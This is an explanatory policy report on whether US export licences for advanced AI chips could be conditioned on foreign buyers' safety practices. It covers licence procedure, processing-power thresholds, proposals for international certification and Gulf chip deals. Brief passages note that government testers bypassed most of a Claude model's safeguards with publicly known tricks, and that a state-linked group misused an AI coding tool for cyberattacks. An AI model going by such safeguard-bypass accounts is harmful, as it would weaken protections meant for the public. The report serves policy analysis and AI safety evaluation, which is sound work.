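# Conditioning access to advanced compute on safety and evaluation practices abroad

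## What would a safety condition on chip exports be?

Developers train and run the most capable AI models on specialised chips, and the United States controls exports of the best of these. For many destinations, the seller needs an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or place. The government can attach conditions to the licence. A safety condition would allow the export only if the buyer, or the buyer's government, adopted some practice meant to keep powerful models from doing serious harm, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release.

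US licences already carry conditions, but mainly to keep the chips from foreign militaries and other barred users. A safety condition would use this old trade policy tool to require practices that AI companies began writing down only in 2023.

### Why chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient of an AI model for a government to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings full of equipment that uses a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Anyone can count the operations a chip performs, so regulators can base rules on the count. Training data, algorithms and finished models are files, which can cross borders undetected.

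Nvidia and AMD lead a small group of chip designers, and one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), dominates production. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip released in 2024, is typical. Nvidia designs it and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

US control over these chips is therefore more legal than physical. US factories fully make only about 10 percent of the chips the country requires, according to a Federal Register document on chip imports, and an H200 bound for Malaysia may never enter the United States. US rules still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules for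 chips, rewrote those rules in November 2026 but kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). How much bargaining power this gives Washington depends on what other suppliers can offer.

For years, US export rules covered chips but not the computing services they provide. In 2009, BIS took the position that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy H200s could therefore rent time on them in a third country. The November 2026 rule narrowed that gap by requiring a licence for chips that will supply large amounts of computing to such companies. A safety condition would face the same problem,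 because the company that buys the chips is often not the one that builds the models.

### How a licence works

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia, one of the countries for which US rules now require a licence, orders 1,000 H200s from a US server maker to rent to a local AI developer.

The seller applies for the licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750*, the portion of the export regulations on licence processing, the exporter must also hold the licence and is responsible for its proper use. BIS examines the goods, the stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If departments disagree, the case goes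 to an operating committee, then an advisory committee, then a review board, and can reach the President. The regulation allows 90 days for the whole process.

If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must tell the applicant in writing what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and it may suspend the 90-day deadline while the foreign parties decide whether to accept them. Time that the State Department spends obtaining assurances from the buyer's government about the use of the goods can also be excluded from the 90 days. The procedure therefore already allows requests to both foreign companies and foreign governments. The rules for these requests don't mention AI safety, but either kind could include a safety condition. The government route looks more awkward because the assurances concern suitable end use, and a promise to pass a law on AI incidents would stretch the meaning of that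 phrase.

A licence condition binds the parties named in the licence. Breaking one violates the export regulations and can bring administrative or criminal penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014). Licences may also contain riders, which provide explanations and reminders but impose no requirements. The exporter is responsible for every condition except those that BIS directs at someone else, and must inform the other parties in writing of the conditions that apply to them.

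In the Malaysian case, BIS could require the data-centre company to report on its customers. To reach the developer, BIS would have to name it on the licence as an end user, or oblige the data-centre company to write the safety requirement into its rental contracts. Each step away from the exporter makes the requirement harder to enforce, because a US server maker has a great deal to lose from a violation, while a Malaysian start-up that rents 200 chips by the month may have no other dealings with the United States.

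BIS also loses leverage over time. Licences generally last four years, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke one without notice. This gives it considerable power over chips that have not yet shipped, and it can even order the return of a cargo in transit. Once the chips are installed in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, for example, BIS can penalise the company or refuse its next order, but it cannot easily recover the hardware.

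If chips later become exportable without a licence, the exporter and the buyer are no longer bound by licence conditions that would not apply to an unlicensed sale. Governments loosen controls for many reasons, including the age of the hardware, so a change unrelated to safety could immediately end a safety condition. Licence conditions also cannot cover sales that never needed a licence, and an ordinary sale to a British company generally needs no licence.

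### Total processing performance

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and on how powerful it is. US rules measure power by total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Data sheets usually give the first two terms already multiplied together, as teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), so the only remaining step is to multiply by the bit length.

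Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists the H200 at 989.5 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, which is 3.3 times the 4,800 at which the strictest category of control starts. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the strictest category if its "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials feared customers would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, but that a TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered gaming chips too.

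TPP can also be added up across a data centre. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above a total TPP of 12 million, which 758 H200s just exceed. At their theoretical full speed, those chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more computation than that poses systemic risk. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

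Total processing performance (TPP) measures hardware. It could be used to determine which exports are large enough for a safety condition to apply, but not whether the buyer behaves safely.

Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security's November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), therefore regulates "advanced SI semiconductors". The order leaves existing laws unchanged, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at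 almost everything, but US official texts now use the term for the whole field, including chips that the bureau called "AI commodities" in January.

### What a condition might require

Proposals for safety conditions tend to draw on practices that leading AI companies already follow to some degree. The broadest is the frontier safety framework, a written policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, a US company, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and tied each level to security measures and limits on release. In May 2025 the company applied its third level, along with the measures tied to it, to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical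 training make chemical or biological weapons. However, each company writes its own framework and can change it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might, for example, place a model in an isolated computer network, hide a file behind some security flaws, and count how often the model retrieves it. The developer, a government body or a third party can run such tests. In November 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried the model on biology, hacking and software tasks, and the US team found that publicly known tricks got past most of the safeguards it tested. The British institute has no statutory power to demand pre-release access and, as Ansari notes, works by agreement with developers. A licence condition could make such access mandatory.

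Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious failures, misuse or security breaches involving an AI system. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on developers of the largest models. A report that Anthropic published in November 2025 gives an idea of what developers might disclose. The company said it had detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and break into a few of them. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic chose what to disclose in that report, whereas a reporting duty sets in advance which events must be reported, to whom and how soon.

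These practices differ in how easily a reluctant buyer could fake them. A consultant could draft a respectable safety framework in a few weeks. An evaluation takes skilled staff and access to the model, and it produces results that someone else can check. Incident reporting is the hardest to judge from outside, because a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have kept quiet about them.

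### Prior and continuing conditions

Conditionality means granting or continuing a benefit only if the recipient adopts specified policies or practices. The International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to its loans, and the European Union attaches them to membership. The recipient must meet a prior condition before receiving the benefit, and must keep meeting a continuing condition afterwards or lose the benefit.

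US chip licences already combine checks before export with commitments about later conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers H200-class chips going to China. Before export, an independent US laboratory must certify that the chips perform as the application describes. The applicant must also vouch for later conduct, for instance that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. None of these conditions concerns how the buyer tests its models for danger.

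A safety condition could apply before export or continue after it. BIS might hold back the Malaysian order until the developer had published a framework, or allow the export and require an evaluation of every new model for as long as the chips ran. BIS has more leverage with a prior condition because the buyer is still waiting for the chips, but the buyer can meet the condition once and then ignore it. A continuing condition covers the behaviour that matters, but BIS has less leverage once the buyer has the chips. Splitting the order helps somewhat. If BIS licensed 250 chips at a time, it could make each new batch depend on the buyer's conduct with the previous one, at least until the last batch arrived.

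Whether a safety condition has worked depends on which of three levels of compliance it reached. Compliance is nominal if a developer publishes a framework or a parliament passes a law and nothing else changes. At the second level, the practice affects decisions, especially ones that cost money, such as delaying a release because of a bad test result. At the third, the practice continues after the chips are installed and Washington has nothing left to approve. Full implementation includes this third level, which takes time to observe. An evaluation run two years after the final delivery, on a model the developer is impatient to sell, is much better evidence that the condition worked than one run in the month before the licence, when the developer is still trying to get the chips.

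## Which schemes have been proposed, and how would they work?

A licence condition binds only the companies on the licence. Most researchers who want to tie chip access to AI safety would go further and have supplier countries sell chips only to countries whose governments regulate their own AI developers. Three of the five main proposals put this duty on the buyer's government, and the other two build conditions into the chip.

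### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies. Much of the design comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, and national regulators act on them. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country's oversight below the international standard, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

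A state would earn its certificate by writing the IAIO's standards into law and showing that it could enforce them. The standards might require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train any model with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. The developer would tell the regulator beforehand what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use, and it or a third party would evaluate the system's risks. AI companies that train on a large scale would need a second kind, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need the third. They would have to account for the chips they bought, protect models from theft, report customers who trained frontier models and turn away unlicensed developers.

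Under this scheme, even a start-up that rents its chips would be directly accountable to its own government. The thresholds are low enough to cover fairly small operations. A Malaysian company with 1,000 H200s would be exactly at the data-centre limit, and at full theoretical speed its chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

Certified states would be able to trade freely in AI with one another. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The import ban would hurt even a country that made its own chips. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law permits both bans because it allows measures needed for safety if they do not discriminate arbitrarily, and has an exception for essential security interests.

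### One country's path through certification

Suppose an imaginary country, Arvenia, has a data-centre company with 3,000 ageing chips, a developer that trains language models on them, and software firms that sell to Europe. The United States, the EU and a few others set up the IAIO and adopt both trade bans. Trager, Kreps and Harack describe this kind of start in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, where a few major players agree on minimum standards and their trade rules push others to join. The data-centre company can no longer order new chips from the founding states, and the software firms lose European customers for any product that contains Arvenian AI.

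Arvenia's parliament passes a licensing law. The text is easy to copy, but the country has nobody who can judge a model evaluation, so it asks the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues designed this service for states too small or poor to build their own regulator. The IAIO's technicians examine the companies' tests and records, while Arvenian officials keep the power to punish companies. Arvenia also has to adopt the two trade bans. The chip ban does not hurt Arvenia because it makes no chips, but the import ban forces some of its firms to give up a cheap foreign model.

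The IAIO's auditors then check the law and the state's capacity to enforce it. They would probably also look at results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does. The FATF, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, judges countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws. Arvenia passes. Its certificate makes chip orders possible, but Washington could still refuse a licence for other reasons, such as a risk of smuggling.

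Two years later the developer starts a large training run without telling the regulator, and the data-centre company fails to report it. Arvenia could keep its certificate if the regulator punished both companies. But the developer is a national favourite, and the minister lets it finish the run, so the state has now broken its own side of the arrangement. The IAIO might first send help, as the aviation agency did after its 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, when experts from four countries trained officials on site. When the minister still does nothing, the IAIO withdraws the certificate, and the laws of every certified state stop chip shipments to Arvenia and bar its AI products.

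At this point the punishment applies by default, so nobody has to organise sanctions. Governments often fail to punish treaty breaches because each would rather let the others bear the burden. Here, a state that wanted to go on selling to Arvenia would have to get the international rules changed. The weakness is that the arrangement depends on a few large markets, and Trager and colleagues accept that if one of them left, others might follow. Arvenia's 3,000 old chips would also keep running, so the developer would be affected only when it needed newer ones.

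The record of the model organisations is encouraging but hard to interpret. By 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell as a result. They also note that aviation accidents dropped from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but better aircraft would have prevented many accidents under any system of audits.

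### Benefits in return for regulation

Arvenia joined because it risked losing chips and customers. A country with little AI industry has less reason to build a regulator, and *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes compensating such countries. The name echoes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to a bargain in which states accepted nuclear inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology.

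Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems from non-members. Developers would test models for specific dangerous abilities before release, and the scheme would cover only models that have them. Governments would identify developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

The states that gain most from AI would pay for the benefits, which would go especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe mentions subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local institutions, and cash. Recipients would take the lead in choosing the benefits. O'Keefe thinks the offer must be ambitious because some poorer countries feel that similar nuclear programmes fell short of their promises, and because China may offer technology with fewer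 strings.

A state could take the benefits and then leave. If these included chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it would keep the means to build or run dangerous systems. Access to a model on a provider's own servers carries less of this risk, because the provider can cut it off as soon as a country breaks the rules, but it cannot recover cash or weights. Continuing conditions are therefore best supported by benefits that keep the recipient dependent, which a government that cares about its independence would probably like least.

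An intergovernmental organisation would write the standards, and members would put them into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy to find lapses. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and software.

JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* supports the plan but questions whether Washington would see enough benefit in it, since some states might exploit US technology and give nothing back. It responds that China would otherwise make the offer first.

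Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to chips as the main reward for meeting AI safeguards. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards for frontier AI and check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards. A country that fell short would get no more until it complied again. Trager and colleagues would normally have the international body audit governments, whereas Belfield would also have it monitor companies and data centres. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest sites and check random chips for tampering.

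Belfield proposes four phases, with the safety condition last. Governments would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then add random audits, followed by security features in the chips. These first three phases help stop smuggling, which governments already want to do. In the fourth, members of the proposed agency would withhold chips from non-member countries. This order is politically sensible because each step is useful on its own, but a government could complete the first three phases without requiring any safety tests.

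### Putting the condition in the chip

These schemes all rely on a foreign government to keep its promises after the chips arrive. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes using the hardware to help check that it does. The paper is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored private computers.

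Under Gomes's "safety-conditioned export framework", chipmakers that built tamper-resistant control modules into their chips could sell to more places. The modules would start with three rules:

- Any training run above a set size would produce a signed record of the computation and the chips involved.
- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copies.
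- Chips would have to check in at regular intervals, and those that missed a check would lose some of their capability but would not shut down at once.

None of these rules requires developers to test models for danger. That requirement comes from a second layer, an international body that would also verify whether developers had completed safety evaluations before release. Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, would do the checking. After a first breach, the violator would have to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the violator would lose its certification, and in serious cases governments could cut off exports.

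Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes basing licence-free exports partly on the security of the chips, and not on the buyer's safety practices. When rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* set out the plan in 2025, a US licence exception let each company in many countries receive about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Burga feared that smugglers would exploit it through shell companies, which cost a few thousand dollars to set up. The plan would cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keep the old limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

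A chipmaker would earn the certificate by showing BIS that it could tell if its chips had moved to a barred country, or that the chips would lose much of their power if someone misused them. BIS would judge the evidence with help from other agencies, and the chipmaker would have to pay for the tests. The chipmaker would also have to report any tampering it learned of, and BIS could revoke the certificate if the protections failed. Under these limits, the Malaysian company that wanted 1,000 H200s could buy about 200 ordinary ones in a year without a licence, or all 1,000 if the chips had the certificate. The certificate would still be valid if the company rented the chips to a developer that had never evaluated a model.

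Burga's plan therefore fails as a safety condition, but it includes a tool that safety conditions need, the renewable operating licence. A supplier can withhold renewal for years after delivering a chip. If the modules resist tampering, BIS or an international body could refuse renewal to a data centre whose customers skipped their evaluations. Burga proposes such licences only to enforce limits on where the chips go and what they do.

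*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using many of the same tools, including chip registries, export controls and limits in the hardware, to stop all training above a certain size. This would be a ban rather than a conditional scheme, because developers could not gain more computing power by improving their safety practices.

### Sovereignty, poorer countries and government programmes

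Governments want to keep control over their own AI companies, and O'Keefe concedes that they would not accept direct regulation by an international body. O'Keefe and Trager and colleagues therefore both leave the rules and penalties to national authorities. This also protects trade secrets, because the regulator that inspects a leading company belongs to its home country. However, a government can be lenient with its own companies, as Arvenia's was.

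Belfield expects a sharper complaint that the Secure Chips Agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have powerful AI and countries that are not. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. Belfield replies that US controls already restrict chip sales worldwide, so an agreement would at least give countries a way to gain access. That argument was stronger in 2024 and early 2025 than it is now, because the Bureau of Industry and Security cancelled the worldwide licence requirement in November 2026. Countries such as Poland and Colombia, which faced no chip restrictions before January 2025, would take on new duties under a safety agreement in return for chips they could buy anyway.

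Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Gomes cites research finding public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics chips that AI needs. Trager and colleagues would offer these countries monitoring as a service and seats on the IAIO's board, and O'Keefe would offer them benefits. Gomes wants development banks and other funders to pay for trial programmes, and regional bodies to control the checking, because otherwise poorer countries would use a system they could not govern. Gomes also fears that governments could use controls built into chips to watch researchers or hinder rival companies, and would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

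Some evidence supports Gomes's warning that restrictions drive people to unsupervised suppliers. US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But the smugglers were evading restrictions that they could not have lifted by changing their practices. A buyer facing a safety condition could get chips legally by meeting it, and might prefer paying for an evaluation to the cost and risk of smuggling.

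No proposal deals well with governments that build powerful AI themselves. Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence systems, hoping that civilian standards will eventually influence them. O'Keefe says that states may find it harder to regulate their own programmes than private companies, and that they may be lenient with national champions for security reasons. A government could meet every civilian requirement, buy the chips, and train its most dangerous model in a defence ministry. The United States, as the supplier, would also need a certificate under Trager and colleagues' scheme, but the JOLT Digest article noted in 2025 that it had no comprehensive federal AI law.

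### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Several of these schemes compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, as a scarce input that suppliers can withhold. Belfield argues that the comparison holds because frontier training, like enrichment, is hard to hide, and chip supply is even more concentrated than nuclear supply. Each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to return to suppliers for new ones.

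O'Keefe admits that the comparison is weak when it comes to civilian use. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and ordinary power stations can run without it. Advanced chips are also used in medicine, science and everyday business, so refusing access to them would do far more harm to people who had done nothing wrong. Belfield would limit this harm by controlling only the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

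The comparison fails once training ends because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied at almost no cost. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s, and concludes that governments should control hardware instead. That is sensible, but a condition on chips can only influence how a developer trains and tests its next model. It does little about a model that someone has already released.

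Belfield's case also assumes that the best models will keep needing far more computing power than weaker ones, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms could undermine this assumption. If the best models came to need less computing power, suppliers would have to control weaker chips too, and interfere with more harmless uses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was under US chip restrictions, released an open-weight model that it said rivalled the leading systems at a fraction of the cost.

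### What governments have adopted

No government has adopted any of the five proposals. The closest the United States came was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped the computing power that companies and countries could import and made importing easier for approved data centres. For one kind of approval, applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the country, a condition much like Burga's. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, never enforced it, and formally cancelled it in November 2026. The cancellation also removed the provisions that Burga had wanted to amend.

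The Bureau of Industry and Security used some of the same methods in the November rule. Four of the five countries it added to the licence list, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, were also on Burga's list of places with a high risk of diversion. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US control system. This is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed, since a whole country could lose trade because its government failed to police its companies. But the offence is letting chips or computing power reach barred users, so a country would not be penalised because its developers never tested a model.

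## What do chip export licences already demand of foreign buyers?

In the past two years, BIS has written rules for some foreign buyers that cover guard patrols at data centres, the past employers of data centre staff, the nationality of a buyer's investors and the customers who rent its chips. These rules mostly govern who can access the chips and the models trained on them, and far fewer rules cover what the models can do.

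Outsiders can check only published licence conditions, because US law generally keeps the contents of individual licences confidential. BIS could have put a safety requirement in one company's licence without the public learning of it. The general rules still show what officials were prepared to ask for.

### Three groups of countries

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (January 2025) was the most ambitious attempt to set terms for the whole world. It lists 18 favoured partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers from these places could order any number of chips after signing a promise not to pass them to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission, or to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

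At the other end were China and other countries under US arms embargoes, whose applications BIS would normally refuse. Most of the world fell in between, and each of these countries could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 49,900 H200s. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Small orders under the 1,700-chip licence exception did not count towards the cap, so the Malaysian company that wanted 1,000 H200s could have bought them by signing a form.

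A government could double its country's cap by making an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says these agreements would spread "shared values regarding the development, deployment, and use of AI". That phrase could easily cover safety testing, but the subjects the document names are export control, clean energy and technology security.

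Clean energy has little to do with keeping chips away from foreign armies, so its inclusion shows that officials were already willing to use chip quotas for goals outside traditional export control.

### What a validated end user promised

Companies could also qualify for more chips themselves by becoming a "validated end user". BIS examines the buyer once, and sellers can then ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS opened the programme to data centres in September 2024, according to its *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), and the Diffusion Rule then split the status in two.

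Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside this group, and no more than 25 percent outside it in total. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

National status was open to companies from nearly everywhere except the embargoed countries, and it covered one country at a time. A company's limit would have risen from about 40,000 H200s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The 2027 limit was more than six times the cap for a whole country, and the company's chips would not have counted towards that cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited the Emirati company G42 as an example of a buyer that could use this route.

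In return, BIS set out 19 guidelines. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for the most sensitive unclassified data that US agencies keep in the cloud, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, its armed forces or its intelligence services.

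The company itself had to be free of ties to barred militaries, stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and report most Chinese investors. It also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so, and had to make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic data collection. Twice a year it had to account for its chips, and national validated end users also had to list their customers. Applicants for national status could show that their chips were still in the country by, for example, measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby secure servers.

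One guideline restricted AI development directly. Without BIS's permission, a validated end user could not train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured countries, or rent chips to a company from outside those countries for that purpose. Even if G42 had bought hundreds of thousands of chips for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed approval to train a frontier model there. The restriction depended on where the training happened and who was doing it, so a developer's safety testing made no difference.

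### Security without safety

Several guidelines resemble safety conditions but concern security. Operators had to keep the weights of advanced models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection, so that a thief could not gradually copy a model. They had to log how customers used the systems. They also had to report any theft, loss or tampering during shipping to BIS within 30 days, and to tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. These incident reports covered missing chips and broken security rules, so the guidelines would not have required an operator to report that a model had helped a customer break into a hospital network.

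BIS also exempted deliberate publication of model weights from all 19 guidelines. An operator could lose its status for letting a thief copy a dangerous model, but a developer could post the same model online without breaking any guideline. A rule designed for safety would address the second case at least as much as the first.

The rule's stated reasons make this gap surprising. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help people without expertise to make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. Most frontier safety frameworks address these dangers. BIS responded by trying to keep the models with approved companies under secure conditions. But a company with good physical security and no Chinese investors can still sell the public a model that explains how to make a nerve agent.

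BIS could add requirements to the 19 guidelines when it granted national status, depending on the risks of the location, but not when it granted universal status. It could therefore have asked an Emirati or Malaysian applicant for model evaluations, but not a British one. The Commerce Department had relevant expertise, since it housed both BIS and the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the Commerce Secretary's speech to an international network of such institutes among its public statements on the rule. However, the guidelines did not include passing an institute's tests.

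The design otherwise suited continuing conditions well. Applicants could get the status by promising to meet the strictest security standards by 15 January 2026, a year after the rule appeared. They would then have outside checks every year and could lose the status if they failed. BIS also planned to cut the normal licence term for these chips from four years to one, so buyers would have had to return more often.

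BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying with it on 15 May 2025, so the most detailed conditions it has written for foreign data centres provide no evidence about implementation. BIS promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal cancellation in November 2026 removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights.

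### The Gulf deals

The same week, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE promised to align its rules with US ones to prevent diversion, and to invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the agreement as part of a ten-year investment framework.

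G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. At the time, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) asked in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* whether Trump had used the United States' considerable leverage to reduce the risks.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not spell them out, so outsiders cannot check whether either company has met them.

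The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls these approvals a blueprint for other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia. It also recommends a fixed period between approval and delivery, because advanced chips are soon outdated and delays cost the buyer money. That complaint is fair, but delays also give BIS time to insist on its conditions. A guaranteed delivery date would weaken any safety condition the buyer had not yet met.

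CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* compares four projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and finds that they vary widely in how much control US companies have over operations and in how clear the rules are. A safety condition would be easier to enforce where a US company runs the data centre, because BIS can penalise that company at home.

BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence, as can two Emirati companies and a group of US companies. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) identifies the Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, which is part of G42, and the US companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

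G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. Other companies can ask to join the list, and BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy interests, including each applicant's ability to follow export rules and its record of doing so. BIS said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Every company on the list must still obey the separate bans on weapons work and on supplying barred users.

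BIS gave mostly political reasons, citing military cooperation against Iran, the UAE's investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its progress in controlling sensitive exports. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, judged it unclear what the United States got in return. For a safety condition, the main problem is timing. Washington removed the licence requirement for the UAE government and its leading AI company while both were still building, and so lost its usual occasion for asking either of them for anything new.

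### G42's safety framework

If US chip policy has already pushed any foreign company towards safety practices, G42 is the most likely case. It wanted large numbers of US chips, and in February 2025, a few weeks after the Diffusion Rule appeared, it published a frontier safety framework. The framework set thresholds for models that could help people create biological threats or carry out cyberattacks.

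An earlier change at G42 does have a clear link to chips. According to the American Security Project, a US think tank, Washington pressed G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese businesses after reports in 2022 that it had passed advanced US chips to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

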